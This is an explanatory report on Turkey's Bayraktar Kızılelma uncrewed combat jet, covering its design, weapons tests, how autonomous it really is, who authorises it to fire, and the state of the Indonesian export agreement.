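# Bayraktar Kızılelma: Turkey's uncrewed combat jet, its autonomy and its export prospects

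## What is the Kızılelma, and how did it reach service?

The Bayraktar Kızılelma is a jet-powered combat aircraft with no pilot on board. The Turkish company Baykar developed it with its own money and tests it at Çorlu, west of Istanbul. It first flew on 14 December 2022, and Baykar delivered the first three to the Turkish forces on 19 November 2026. The name means "red apple", which in Turkish mythology stands for an ideal but distant goal, as Jennings (2024) noted in *Türkiye flies first production standard Kizilelma ‘loyal wingman’ UCAV*.

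Baykar made its name with two slow, propeller-driven armed drones, the light TB2 and the heavier, twin-engined Akıncı. A TB2 cruises at about 70 knots and can stay in the air for about a day, which suits it to watching a road or a trench line, but its low speed leaves it exposed to fighters and modern air defences. The Kızılelma cruises more than five times as fast as the TB2 but can fly for only about three hours. According to Army Recognition's *Baykar to deliver first Kizilelma unmanned fighter jet to Turkish Air Force* (2026), the jet also lets Turkey's air force find, track and attack fast jet aircraft without sending a crewed fighter, which the two older drones cannot do.

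The Kızılelma is an armed uncrewed combat aircraft, or UCAV, which flies by remote command, its own software or both. It carries an AESA radar, which steers its beam electronically instead of swinging a dish, so it can search the sky and track several targets almost at once. Such a radar makes a beyond-visual-range missile useful because it can find targets too far away to see. A "loyal wingman", the phrase in Jennings's headline, is an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside a crewed one and takes direction from it. In early tests of both capabilities, the Kızılelma fired a missile at a target drone in November 2025 and took part in a formation trial with Italian M-346 jets in 2026.

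### What the design buys and what it costs

The aircraft is 14.5 metres long and has a 10-metre wingspan. Quwa's *Indonesia Becomes Global Launch Customer for Baykar’s KIZILELMA Unmanned Fighter* (2026) describes the layout as a canard-delta, which has a triangular main wing with a pair of small movable surfaces, the canards, ahead of it. A delta wing is thin for its area, which keeps drag down at high speed, and it has room inside for fuel. In slow flight, however, the aircraft has to raise its nose steeply to get enough lift, which increases drag. The canards help lift the nose, improve the airflow over the main wing and let the aircraft turn harder. But they also add moving edges at the front, where smoothness matters most for a low signature.

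An aircraft with a low radar signature reflects little of a radar's energy back to the receiver. This signature is measured as a radar cross-section. The distance at which a given radar can detect an aircraft varies with the fourth root of the cross-section, so halving that distance means cutting the cross-section by a factor of sixteen. In a press release reprinted in Naval News' *Unmanned Fighter Jet Bayraktar KIZILELMA Hits Target in First Air-to-Air Test-Firing* (2025), Baykar claims that the Kızılelma has a much lower cross-section than existing fighters, but it gives no number, so nobody outside the company can work out how much closer the aircraft could get before a radar detects it.

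Kızılelma has an internal weapons bay because weapons carried under the wings increase its radar signature. Army Recognition counts eight weapon stations, six under the wings and two inside the fuselage. Using only the internal stations keeps the aircraft hard to detect, but limits it to a few weapons that fit inside the bay. Quwa's *Kızılelma Releases Weapons From Its Internal Bay for the First Time* (2026) describes two further difficulties. The bomb has to drop cleanly through the disturbed air around the open bay, and the open doors briefly enlarge the radar signature. Baykar has not disclosed how long the doors stay open.

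The Kızılelma carried both the air-to-air missile of November 2025 and the supersonic ground-attack missile of July 2026 under its wings. The weapons that Baykar has released from the internal bay are a guided bomb and a glide bomb. Baykar has yet to demonstrate air combat with the missiles carried inside to keep the aircraft's signature low.

Alongside the Murad radar, the aircraft carries two sensors that detect light and heat. Toygun is an electro-optical system for identifying and aiming at targets, and Karat is an infrared search-and-track set that detects the heat of other aircraft. Radar measures distance directly, but its transmissions can reveal the aircraft. Karat avoids this risk because it transmits nothing, but cloud blocks it and it measures distance poorly. TurDef's *Two KIZILELMA Unmanned Fighters Set for Delivery in 2026* dates the first flights with all three sensors to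 the last three months of 2025, almost three years after the aircraft first flew.

### Weight, engines and versions

Baykar gives a maximum take-off weight of 8.5 tonnes, a payload of 1.5 tonnes, a cruising speed of Mach 0.6 and a maximum speed of Mach 0.9. Army Recognition and Quwa put the combat radius at 500 nautical miles. In September 2024 Jennings expected a take-off weight of only 6 tonnes, and Naval News still printed roughly that figure in November 2025. The payload stayed the same while the weight rose, so the extra 2.5 tonnes must be some mixture of structure, engine, equipment and fuel.

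The version names are confusing because Baykar's scheme has changed. Army Recognition's *Indonesia to receive up to 60 Kizilelma unmanned fighters from Türkiye* sets out the three versions Baykar announced in 2022. Version A has one Ukrainian AI-25TLT engine and stays below the speed of sound. Version B has one AI-322F, a more powerful Ukrainian engine, and comes close to Mach 1, while version C would have two AI-322Fs for higher speed. In January 2023 Oryx (2023), a website that tracks military equipment, listed four versions with one or two of these engines. Baykar's own specifications now list A, B, CA, CB and D, without explaining the last three. Quwa reports that the serial airframe S2 flies with a single AI-322F, so going by the engine, the production aircraft match version B, and a supersonic Kızılelma is still only planned.

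The AI-322F engine has an afterburner, which sprays extra fuel into the exhaust for a burst of thrust. Without the afterburner, the engine produces 24.5 kilonewtons (its dry thrust). With it, Army Recognition reports about 41 kilonewtons and Quwa reports 44. Thrust divided by weight gives a rough measure of how quickly an aircraft can climb and accelerate. An 8.5-tonne aircraft weighs 83.4 kilonewtons (8,500 × 9.81 newtons), so its dry thrust-to-weight ratio is 0.29 (24.5 ÷ 83.4).

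| Engine setting | Thrust (kN) | Thrust-to-weight at 8.5 t | Thrust-to-weight at 6 t |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-25TLT | 16.9 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| AI-322F, dry | 24.5 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| AI-322F, afterburner | 41 to 44 | 0.49 to 0.53 | 0.70 to 0.75 |

The added weight offset much of the bigger engine's extra thrust. At 8.5 tonnes, the aircraft has the same thrust-to-weight ratio with the AI-322F, without afterburner, as it would have had at 6 tonnes with the old engine.

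Baykar says the Kızılelma is comparable in size to the F-16. With a late-model engine, the F-16 produces roughly 130 kilonewtons of thrust in afterburner and weighs at most about 19 tonnes, which gives a thrust-to-weight ratio of about 0.7. With a light load, the ratio exceeds 1. In steady flight, the sine of the climb angle equals thrust minus drag, divided by weight. If drag is a tenth of weight, which is a guess but a reasonable one for a jet at an efficient speed, the fully loaded Kızılelma could climb at about 11 degrees on dry thrust and about 24 degrees with afterburner, compared with about 37 degrees for the fully loaded F-16 with afterburner. These figures are for sea level and decrease with altitude as the engines lose thrust.

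Top speed depends less on thrust-to-weight ratio than on drag and air intake design, but a modest ratio means the aircraft takes longer to reach its top speed and loses speed faster in a hard turn. A Kızılelma would therefore do badly in a close turning fight with a crewed fighter of the F-16's class. It has a better chance if it fires from a distance before the other side has found it, which depends mostly on its radar, missile and low signature.

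The range figures also leave little slack. At 400 knots, flying 500 nautical miles and back takes two and a half hours, out of a stated endurance of "3+" hours. That leaves half an hour or somewhat more to find a target, attack it and land with fuel in reserve. Even this is a little generous, because Mach 0.6 equals 400 knots only near sea level, where sound travels fastest. At 25,000 feet, the aircraft's normal operating altitude, it is about 360 knots, and the round trip takes two and three-quarter hours. Any use of the afterburner would also shorten the endurance. In practice, the Kızılelma can strike at 500 nautical miles but can patrol only much closer to base. At half that distance, it would have an hour and a half or more over the target area.

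### From concept images to delivery

Baykar published the first concept images on 20 July 2021. According to the chronology in Anadolu Agency's *Türkiye’nin ilk insansız savaş uçağı KIZILELMA envantere girdi* (2026), the first airframe entered the production line in March 2022 and flew that December, ahead of Baykar's target of 2023. Testing then went slowly at first, with the twelfth test flight coming only in June 2023.

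A third prototype, PT-3, flew in September 2024, 21 months after the first. Baykar called it the production prototype and had made many changes, including to the structure and electronics. The company also used it to test the afterburning engine. Series production was under way by August 2025, according to a Turkish television interview with Baykar's chairman, Selçuk Bayraktar, reported in *Türkiye launches Kızılelma drone production with Ukrainian AI-322F engine* (Cherevko, 2025).

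Kızılelma first released weapons on 8 October 2025, when PT-3 made two flights at Çorlu. It dropped a Tolun glide bomb on the first flight and a bomb with a Teber-82 guidance kit on the second, and Baykar's *DIRECT HIT ON FIRST STRIKE FROM BAYRAKTAR KIZILELMA!* (2025) reports that both hit. Quwa later wrote that the October flights carried the weapons without releasing them. That looks like a mistake, since Baykar announced the hits the same evening and TurDef also lists a firing that month. The evidence for the hits is Baykar's own account, as it is for most results from the test programme.

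In July 2026 the tests moved to a production aircraft, S2. It flew to Merzifon air base in northern Turkey, took off with two JET-230 supersonic missiles under its wings and fired one at a target at sea from more than 120 kilometres away. Baykar's *BAYRAKTAR KIZILELMA STRIKES WITH SUPERSONIC MISSILE* (2026) is dated 13 July, while Hürriyet Daily News' *Bayraktar KIZILELMA completes supersonic missile firing test* puts the flight on 11 July. S2 fired from its internal bay for the first time on 25 July, using a Teber-82, and again on 28 July, using a Tolun. Both weapons hit their targets, according to Baykar's *KIZILELMA SUCCESSFULLY COMPLETES FIRST FIRING TESTS FROM ITS INTERNAL WEAPONS BAY* (2026).

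The first of the two bay weapons, the Teber-82, is a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one. Its maker expects half of all drops to land within three metres of the aim point. The kit is cheap, but the aircraft has to fly close to the target. The second, the Tolun, glides up to 57 kilometres and can break through about a metre of reinforced concrete, so the aircraft can stay outside the reach of many short- and medium-range air-defence missiles. Baykar did not disclose the release height, speed or range in either test, as Quwa pointed out, which makes it harder to judge how the Kızılelma would fare in such an attack.

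On 19 November 2026 Baykar announced that three aircraft had passed their acceptance tests and that the programme had reached 600 sorties. That is about 13 sorties a month across all the airframes over nearly four years, a fair amount for a new type, though the total includes both test and training flights. President Erdoğan confirmed the delivery the same day in a post quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye’s Kızılelma unmanned fighter jet enters service*. Baykar referred only to "security forces", while Erdoğan named the Turkish Armed Forces.

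The Kızılelma entered service in 2026, as Baykar and Turkish officials had said throughout 2025 that it would, but it missed a more specific target. In January 2026 Halil Akar, who runs Baykar's flight test centre, promised two production aircraft in the first quarter of the year. By May the company's spokesperson was saying only that deliveries should begin during the year, according to *SAHA 2026* (Kadidal and Sharma, 2026). Baykar eventually delivered three aircraft, more than seven months after Akar's deadline. Two production aircraft already existed in January, so a shortage of airframes does not explain the delay. New weapons were still being tested on S2 in July, which suggests that testing took longer than planned.

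A squadron needs trained pilots and technicians, as well as delivered aircraft, before it is ready to fight. Army Recognition describes a five-month course for the pilots, who fly the aircraft from the ground and need 30 successful sorties to qualify, and a four-month course for the technicians. Baykar planned to start that training in 2026.

### Flying from a ship

Baykar lists take-off and landing on short-deck carriers among the aircraft's features. The Turkish Navy has one such ship, TCG Anadolu, an amphibious assault ship about 230 metres long with a ramp at the bow and no catapult. A larger carrier, MUGEM, is under construction, and Naval News reports that the Kızılelma should fly from both.

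A Kızılelma would probably have to give up some range or payload to take off from TCG Anadolu, because its thrust is limited. With full afterburner and at maximum weight, it accelerates at a little under half the force of gravity. After a 200-metre run it would be moving at about 83 knots along the deck, and if the ship steams at 20 knots into still air, its airspeed would be about 103 knots. A loaded jet usually needs 130 knots or more to fly. The ramp makes up part of the difference by launching the aircraft upwards, so that it can keep accelerating after it leaves the deck. Carrying less fuel and fewer weapons also helps. At 6 tonnes, if the aircraft can carry useful fuel at that weight, its airspeed at the end of the run would be about 120 knots.

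Landing is the harder part. An aircraft approaching at 130 knots closes at 110 knots on a ship sailing ahead of it at 20. Stopping within 150 metres then requires a deceleration slightly greater than that of gravity, and wheel brakes provide about half of that. Navies solve this with a hook under the aircraft's tail and a cable across the deck, which require a stronger airframe and machinery below deck to absorb the energy. The software also has to put the aircraft down on a short strip that pitches and rolls. An uncrewed jet can do all this, since the US Navy's experimental X-47B made arrested landings on a carrier in 2013.

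After landing, the aircraft has to clear the strip and park among helicopters and other drones. With no pilot on board to follow the deck crew's hand signals, it needs another way to receive their instructions. The crew also has to keep clear of its hot exhaust on a crowded deck.

There is no public record of the Kızılelma flying from a ship. Naval News published a Turkish defence ministry photograph of one on TCG Anadolu's flight deck, but a crane or lorry could have put it there. The chronology that Anadolu Agency published on the day of delivery lists more than a dozen milestones but no deck take-off or landing, which Baykar would be unlikely to omit. The confusion arises because another Baykar aircraft, the TB3, took off from TCG Anadolu and landed on it on 19 November 2024 (Janes, 2024). The TB3 is a propeller drone with folding wings and is far slower, so its success is weak evidence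 that the jet can do the same. In May 2025 the headline of Army Recognition's *Türkiye’s KIZILELMA Unmanned Fighter Jet Set to Join Turkish Navy Carrier Fleet* (2025) gave 2026 as the date for that step. With 2026 almost over, no one has announced that any of the three delivered aircraft is based at sea.

### The first uncrewed fighter in service?

Baykar describes the Kızılelma as the world's first uncrewed fighter to enter service. According to Al-Monitor's *Turkey’s unmanned Kizilelma fighter jet enters military service* (2026), however, China's GJ-11, a stealthy jet drone, entered service in 2025, while the United States and Australia are still testing comparable aircraft or preparing them for service. If Baykar's claim is about uncrewed jet-powered combat aircraft, China was first by about a year.

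Baykar's claim holds only if "fighter" means an aircraft for shooting down other aircraft. The GJ-11 is a flying wing without a tail or canards, a shape that favours stealth over manoeuvrability. Its main role is bombing, and GJ stands for the Chinese word for attack. The Kızılelma has an air-combat radar and has destroyed a flying target with a radar-guided missile. By that definition, Baykar has a reasonable case, although China publishes little about what the GJ-11 carries.

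The Turkish wording makes the matter less clear. Anadolu Agency wrote that Turkey was the first country to bring an "insansız savaş uçağı" into its inventory. Turkish speakers use "savaş uçağı" for a fighter jet, but it literally means "warplane", and the GJ-11 is also an uncrewed warplane. Even in the narrower sense, the case for calling the Kızılelma a fighter rests mainly on one missile shot at a target drone, in a test that Baykar and the air force arranged.

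## What can it do without a human, and who decides to fire?

Baykar calls the Kızılelma autonomous, a word that covers three abilities with little in common technically: flying without a pilot (taxiing, taking off, cruising and landing), coordinating with other aircraft (holding a position beside them or sharing out a task), and choosing a target and attacking it. A test of one ability is poor evidence for another. Airliners have landed themselves in fog since the 1960s, for example, but that doesn't suggest they could fight. Coverage of the Kızılelma nevertheless often treats a formation flight as evidence of autonomous air combat.

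### Flying itself and keeping formation

The clearest example of the Kızılelma flying itself is K-SWARM, a joint trial with the Italian company Leonardo in May 2026. The aircraft taxied and took off autonomously before it joined a crewed jet, according to The Aviationist's *Leonardo's M-346 Controls Baykar's Kizilelma* (2026). The companies did not mention the landing. Baykar's TB2 and Akıncı land automatically, so the Kızılelma probably does too.

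In April 2023, four months after the first flight, a Kızılelma flew in close formation with an Akıncı. Shephard Media's *AKINCI and KIZILELMA UAVs’ autonomous flight in close formation* reports that Baykar's chairman, Selçuk Bayraktar, called it the first autonomous close formation flight by two UCAVs. The Kızılelma reached 630 km/h in the same tests, but it must have done so outside the formation flight, because the propeller-driven Akıncı is much slower.

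On 27 December 2025, two prototypes, PT3 and PT5, took off one after the other from Çorlu and moved into close formation. TurDef's *Two KIZILELMA Prototypes Fly Side-by-Side Autonomously* reports that they flew 15 to 20 metres apart and communicated over a Turkish datalink called Azra. According to Turkish Minute (2025), Baykar said no human intervened in the formation part of the flight. The pair also flew a combat air patrol, a standard mission to guard an area of airspace, along a route Baykar had set in advance.

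Two aircraft hold formation by cooperating. Each works out its own position and sends it to the other. The follower's software subtracts one position from the other, compares the result with the gap it should keep, and steers to remove the difference. Positions from satellite navigation can be several metres out, but two receivers close together have much the same error, so most of it cancels in the subtraction.

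Delay does more harm. If the leader accelerates sideways towards the follower at 1 g and the follower receives that information a second late, the gap shrinks by about 5 metres (½ × 9.81 × 1²), or a quarter to a third. With a delay of a tenth of a second, it shrinks by 5 centimetres. A fast link solves much of the problem, and the leader can also signal a turn before starting it. *Formation Flight of UAVs*, an article in Inside Unmanned Systems by a supplier of such software, describes a system in which the aircraft exchange both their positions and their intended movements. Following a set route is easier still, because the software has every point on it before take-off.

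The Kızılelma's radar must estimate a target's position and speed from echoes, because the target sends it no data and its pilot will turn, dive or jam the radar to spoil the estimate. A missile averaging 900 metres per second takes about a minute to travel 50 kilometres, and in that time a jet flying at 250 metres per second can cover 15 kilometres in any direction. A person or software must also judge whether the aircraft is hostile, when to fire and when to break off, and the best choice depends on what the opponent does next.

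Baykar concluded in *BAYRAKTAR KIZILELMA PERFORMS FORMATION FLIGHT USING SMART FLEET AUTONOMY* (2025) that its aircraft were "capable of performing air defense missions as part of an autonomous fleet", which goes well beyond what the two prototypes did in the December flight. Baykar mentioned no intruder, and Haluk Görgün, who heads Turkey's defence procurement agency, described the flight as simulating a patrol. Quwa's *Baykar Doubles K2 Kamikaze Drone Swarm to Ten Aircraft* (2026) makes the same distinction for Baykar's K2 attack drone. A flight of ten K2s showed that they could keep formation and navigate relative to each other, but target detection and strike remained claims about the system as a whole.

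Two Kızılelmas later flew a "free formation" without fixed spacing. Yüzde 100 Yerli's *New Phase in Unmanned Fleet Goal*, an article on a promotional trade site, presents this as proof that the aircraft can reroute around threats and divide tasks among themselves. It describes no threat, real or simulated, that they reacted to. Flying in a loose, changing formation is harder than holding a fixed one, but it is still coordination between aircraft that share their positions.

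### K-SWARM: orders from another cockpit

In the K-SWARM trial, the partner was a crewed M-346 Fighter Attack jet that Leonardo owned and brought to Çorlu. An Italian Air Force T-346A flew alongside as the chase aircraft. Leonardo's engineers had first developed the tactics and software in Turin laboratories linked to an M-346 simulator at Venegono. Jennings (2026) reports in *Baykar, Leonardo demonstrate CUC-T under K-Swarm programme* that the companies did not announce the May 2026 flights until 22 June.

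According to the companies' statement, reprinted as EDR Magazine's *Leonardo and Baykar set major milestone for advanced crewed/uncrewed capability development*, the Kızılelma's software handled the taxi, the take-off and the approach to the M-346. The M-346 crew then took what the companies call "full control", ordering changes of position, separations and rejoins, which the Kızılelma carried out. So the crew decided which formation to fly and when to change it, and the software did the steering. This is close to how a flight leader directs a human wingman. The companies did not disclose what the ground station could do in the meantime, though it could presumably have taken back control of the aircraft.

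They reported no target and no weapon, so the trial tested only flying and coordination. They promised more complex tests "in the coming months", but Baykar (2026) lists no second round in its news index up to early November.

The trial is also slightly at odds with Baykar's own idea of the aircraft. In the Atlantic Council's *Q&A with Haluk Bayraktar*, from June 2025, the company's chief executive said Baykar did not envision the Kızılelma as a loyal wingman, though it could in theory serve as one. Haluk Bayraktar, Selçuk's brother, expected it to operate on its own, with a fleet control system and few operators. The difference matters for who fires, because a wingman's human supervisor sits in a cockpit nearby, sees much the same situation and has a short radio link. In the fleet arrangement, supervisors may be hundreds of kilometres away, each watching several aircraft.

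### The shots at an F-16 and a target drone

Baykar announced the first air-to-air test on 19 November 2025. During a flight of an hour and 45 minutes at about 15,000 feet, one Turkish F-16 flew beside the Kızılelma while another served as the target. According to Baykar's *HISTORIC TRIAL FOR BAYRAKTAR KIZILELMA* (2025), the Murad radar detected the second F-16 at 30 miles and locked on, tracking it closely enough to aim a missile. The Kızılelma then sent the F-16's position and velocity to a Gökdoğan missile under its wing. The missile was not released. An electronic signal took the place of a launch, and a simulation showed a direct hit.

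Machines detected and tracked the target and transferred the data, but the test plan had set which aircraft was the target before takeoff. Baykar did not say who or what ordered the simulated launch, or whether the F-16 tried to escape. It called the jet "highly maneuverable", which describes the type of aircraft rather than how it flew in the test. The simulated hit also depends on how well the software models the missile and the target. The radar lock and the data transfer are more reliable results because they involved real equipment.

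Ten days later, off Sinop on the Black Sea coast, the fifth prototype fired a real Gökdoğan at a fast, jet-powered target drone. The Murad radar again detected and tracked the target. Yaylali's *Kizilelma UCAV demonstrates BVR combat capability with Gökdogan missile* cites Aselsan, the radar's maker, as saying that the aircraft's identification friend-or-foe set was switched on. The set sends a coded question, and a friendly aircraft's transponder returns the right code. A missing reply doesn't prove that an aircraft is hostile, because a friend's transponder may be broken. This hardly mattered in the test, since the organisers had launched the target themselves. In a war, identifying the target would be one of the hardest steps, and no one has reported a test of it.

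The missile needs the target's position before launch because its own radar has a shorter range than the aircraft's. Baykar had checked that data transfer in the F-16 trial and did not describe it again. Baykar wrote in *A NEW CHAPTER IN AVIATION HISTORY!* (2025) that "KIZILELMA fired" the missile, which would be true whether an operator on the ground or software made the decision. Aselsan said that a secure datalink was active, so an operator could have given the order. The commander of the Turkish air force and Selçuk Bayraktar were watching from F-16s in the air. It would be surprising if the organisers had let software release a live missile near them without anyone's approval, but that is a guess from the circumstances.

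After launch, the Gökdoğan could guide itself to the target. A small radar in its nose, called a seeker, finds the target in the last part of the flight. Yaylali describes it as a fire-and-forget missile with a range of more than 65 kilometres that can also accept corrections from the aircraft in flight. Nobody has disclosed whether the Kızılelma sent any corrections, how far away the target was, or whether the target manoeuvred. This kind of terminal guidance is not specific to drones, as crewed fighters have carried missiles with such seekers since the 1970s.

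Baykar wrongly announced that no other uncrewed aircraft had ever achieved air-to-air firing. An American Predator drone fired a Stinger at an Iraqi fighter in 2002 and missed, and a Reaper destroyed a small target drone with a heat-seeking missile in 2017. The company's narrower claim, that this was the first uncrewed fighter to hit a jet-powered target with a beyond-visual-range missile, is better supported. TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* also puts the Kızılelma ahead of its nearest rival.

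Boeing's rival MQ-28 Ghost Bat shot down a jet-powered drone over the Woomera range in South Australia on 8 December 2025, nine days after the Turkish test. Boeing (2025) gave a much fuller account of who did what. An operator aboard an E-7A, a crewed radar plane, took charge of the MQ-28 once it was airborne. A crewed F/A-18F identified and tracked the target, and all three aircraft shared the data. The MQ-28 adjusted its position, received authorisation from the E-7A and fired.

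| Step | Simulated shot at the F-16 | Live shot off Sinop | MQ-28 shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and tracking | Kızılelma's own radar | Kızılelma's own radar | Crewed F/A-18F |
| Identification | Target known in advance | Friend-or-foe set active; target known in advance | Crewed F/A-18F |
| Order to fire | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Operator aboard the E-7A |
| Guidance after launch | None, as the missile stayed on the wing | Missile's own seeker; any corrections not disclosed | Missile's own seeker; any corrections not disclosed |
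| Result | Simulated hit | Hit | Hit |

The Kızılelma used its own radar, whereas the MQ-28 relied on a crewed jet, so the Turkish aircraft did more of the work itself. The Australian test is more informative about human authority. A person approved the shot, yet Boeing called it an "autonomous weapon engagement". The Australian Department of Defence (2025) used more restrained language, describing the MQ-28 as a loyal wingman and "one of the first" aircraft of its type to hit an aerial target. A manufacturer can evidently call an attack "autonomous" even when a human authorised it, and Baykar may well be doing the same.

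### Attacks on the ground

The other weapon tests all involved targets on land or at sea, and again Baykar did not say who released the weapons. The test most relevant to autonomy took place in late June 2026, when the Kızılelma used its Toygun optical sensor to mark a fixed ground target with a laser and hit it with two guided bombs. Quwa's *KIZILELMA Strikes with ASELSAN’s TOYGUN in First Fully Indigenous Guidance Test* (2026) concludes that the aircraft can find and attack "its own targets". In context, this means that it needs no second aircraft or soldier on the ground to hold the laser on the target. An operator could have picked the target through the Toygun camera, and since it was a fixed object on a test range, somebody had certainly chosen it beforehand. Baykar reported that the firings of October 2025 and July 2026 also hit set targets.

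The Kızılelma apparently took no part in Ateş Serbest-2026, a Turkish live-fire exercise in October 2026. Baykar's statement, carried in Memleket's *BAYKAR ateş serbest-2026’da müşterek harekât kabiliyetleri ile nefes kesti*, names six Baykar products but not the Kızılelma. Five K2 drones, linked to a ground station, coordinated a swarm of 20 smaller Sivrisinek munitions, ten of which dived on targets that were again chosen in advance. Baykar's most ambitious public display of coordinated attack has thus come from cheap one-way drones.

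### What Baykar has published about the software

Baykar credits the formation flight of December 2025 to an "autonomous combat pilot" running on its smart fleet autonomy software. The company has used that term only for formation flying and the patrol, although it suggests a program that can fight. Baykar has not explained in its announcements how the program works or what it decides.

Baykar developed the software in a hardware-in-the-loop laboratory, according to the K-SWARM partners. There, engineers connect the aircraft's real computers to a simulator that feeds them artificial sensor signals. The computers react as they would in the air, but a fault can't crash a real aircraft, and engineers can repeat a dangerous situation as often as they like. Baykar must have done much of its testing this way, because by the F-16 trial, almost three years after the first flight, the Kızılelma had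 logged only a little over 55 hours of test flying.

It is unclear whether any of this software uses machine learning. Formation flying does not require it, since conventional control equations are enough. In Daily Sabah's *Baykar CTO highlights role of AI in unmanned technologies* (2023), Selçuk Bayraktar spoke of research on AI to improve flight safety and help the aircraft perceive its surroundings. In Ukrinform's *Haluk Bayraktar, CEO of Baykar* (2025), his brother predicted that swarms would replace single aircraft within ten years, and saw Baykar's role as designing the AI that would serve as their brain. The method matters for weapons because engineers can analyse a written rule line by line, but they have to test a trained network case by case, and it may behave unexpectedly in a case they did not test.

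### Who has the authority to fire?

Baykar's leaders have consistently promised a role for humans but have not said exactly what it is. In April 2023 Selçuk Bayraktar described the Kızılelma as highly autonomous but "under human purview of course" (Reuters, *Turkey's Baykar plans production of new air combat drone next year*, 2023). That August he added that Baykar's AI work was not meant to replace humans completely, "especially on armed platforms". Stickney's *Turkish Drone Manufacturer Unveils Next-Gen Military Drones Equipped with AI* attributes a firmer statement to him: "The operator must always be in charge of firing decisions." The article is undated and does not identify the interview, so it is weak support for what would be the company's clearest commitment.

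"Purview" can cover different levels of human control. The aircraft is under an operator's purview if they approve every shot, or if they only watch and can call off an attack. It is arguably still under a commander's purview if they set the rules before take-off and then lost contact.

In December 2025, Baykar said it expects Kızılelma fleets to perform patrol and interception missions "autonomously". This need not contradict its chairman, because most peacetime interceptions end without a shot. The fighter flies up to a stray aircraft, identifies it and escorts it away. Software could do this and leave the decision to fire to a person. But Baykar did not exclude that decision from its forecast, and wartime interceptions usually involve shooting.

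Leonardo and Baykar were more careful in June 2026. They want uncrewed aircraft to move step by step from remote piloting to autonomy "while maintaining full control and decision-making". This probably means that the crew makes the decisions and the software flies the aircraft, as in the May trial. Keeping that control becomes harder as the number of aircraft grows. A pilot who directs one Kızılelma can study each target it finds, but an operator with four or five, in an air battle where a missile arrives within a minute, may have a few seconds for each target and little choice but to accept what the software proposes. Haluk Bayraktar said in 2025 that AI would assist with the "delegation of command", but did not specify which commands.

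Any approval from outside the aircraft also depends on a radio link, which an enemy will try to jam. The supplier's system described in Inside Unmanned Systems can keep aircraft in formation without a ground station, but firing weapons raises harder questions. If the Kızılelma needs fresh approval to fire, it cannot fire while the link is jammed. If it may complete an attack that an operator has already approved, it can still attack, but the target may have moved or civilians may have arrived since the approval. If it may pick new targets by itself, it can keep attacking while the link is jammed, and its operator cannot stop it. Baykar has not said in its test announcements which rule the Kızılelma follows, or whether the air force that owns it can change the setting.

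## Who will buy it, and what could limit sales?

Baykar says it exported $2.2 billion worth of equipment in 2025, about 90% of its revenue, and it has agreements with 40 countries for the TB2 and the Akıncı. Those customers know the company, and many have crews who trained with it, so they should be more willing to consider the Kızılelma.

The TB2's sales are a poor guide to how many Kızılelmas will sell. The TB2 gave countries with small air forces an armed aircraft they could afford, and it had already destroyed tanks and air-defence vehicles in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. The Kızılelma has no combat record, and its buyers must also pay for jet engine overhauls and radar-guided missiles. Some of the countries that can afford this are developing their own alternatives. Newdick (2026) names the United States, China, Australia and European countries in *Turkish Kizilelma Fighter Drone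 Declared Operational*. It is unknown how much more the jet costs than a TB2, because Baykar has not published a price and no reliable estimate exists.

"We are not really marketing KIZILELMA," Baykar's chief executive, Haluk Bayraktar, also said in Yuzde100Yerli's *We Had No Plans to Sell KIZILELMA*. He said that Turkey's own needs came first, and that Indonesia had been asking for a contract for more than a year while Baykar waited for the tests to progress. Sellers have reason to describe customers as eager, but Indonesian officials have since shown real interest.

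### The Indonesian agreement

Baykar signed an agreement with Republikorp, a private Indonesian defence group, at the SAHA arms fair in Istanbul on 6 May 2026. Baykar said it would deliver 12 aircraft, starting in 2028. Hürriyet Daily News' *Baykar signs first KIZILELMA export deal with Indonesia* (2026) reports an option for four more fleets of 12, which would bring the total to 60. A Baykar spokesperson told Kadidal and Sharma that the delivery could grow "to 48", but this probably refers to the 48 aircraft in the option rather than the total.

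The two companies had formed a joint venture in February 2025 to build the TB3 and the Akıncı in Indonesia, and the new agreement extends it. Indonesia's share of Kızılelma production is less clear. According to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye's Baykar signs deal to sell unmanned fighter jet to Indonesia* (2026), the plan includes both production and maintenance centres. Kadidal and Sharma mention only a proposal for maintenance, repair and overhaul facilities, and Quwa adds workforce development. A production line needs tooling, design data and suppliers in addition to the spare parts, test equipment and trained technicians that a maintenance centre needs, and it raises an export-control problem that maintenance does not.

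It is also unclear which version Indonesia wants. Some accounts name the Kızılelma-C, the planned twin-engined model. Arab News' *Indonesia, Turkiye team up to develop next-gen autonomous combat drones* (2026) describes a plan to develop the next generation of the aircraft together, which would fit a version that does not exist yet. But Baykar's announcement of the 12 aircraft refers only to the "Bayraktar Kızılelma". If Indonesia wants the twin-engined model, Baykar has about two years to build, test and start delivering it, whereas the single-engined aircraft took almost four years to go from first flight to service.

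Five months after the signing, Indonesia's defence ministry said that it had no contract to buy the Kızılelma and had not committed to acquiring it. Indonesia Defense Magazine reported the statement on 12 October 2026 under a headline that describes the purchase as "masih penjajakan", or still exploratory.

The ministry's statement and Baykar's announcement can both be true. Republikorp can agree with Baykar on numbers, dates and a share of the work, but only the ministry can buy the aircraft for the Indonesian military. To do so, it has to adopt a requirement, find the money (often a foreign loan, which the finance ministry must approve) and sign a contract. The May agreement prepares the industrial side of such a purchase. Press coverage blurred the difference. Republika (2026), for example, reported a purchase contract in its headline but described a framework agreement between two companies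 in its text.

Indonesia's defence ministry has placed state orders for two other types of aircraft, signing the contracts itself. Antara News' *Indonesia buys 12 Italian Leonardo M-346F Block 20 jets* (2026) reported that the ministry finalised its contract with Leonardo in July 2026. A year earlier, the ministry signed for 48 Kaans, the crewed stealth fighter that Turkish Aerospace is developing.

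| Aircraft | Number | Who signed for Indonesia | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaan | 48 | Defence ministry | July 2025 |
| Kızılelma | 12, with an option for 48 more | Republikorp | May 2026 |
| M-346F | 12 | Defence ministry | July 2026 |

Even a contract signed by a ministry does not guarantee delivery. Rahmat (2025) reported in *Indonesia inks contract for 48 Kaan fighter aircraft* that it was unclear how Indonesia would pay for the Kaans. Indonesia also signed a contract for 11 Russian Su-35 fighters in 2018 but never received them. The Kızılelma would compete for funding with the Kaan, the M-346F and the 42 French Rafales that Indonesia has ordered.

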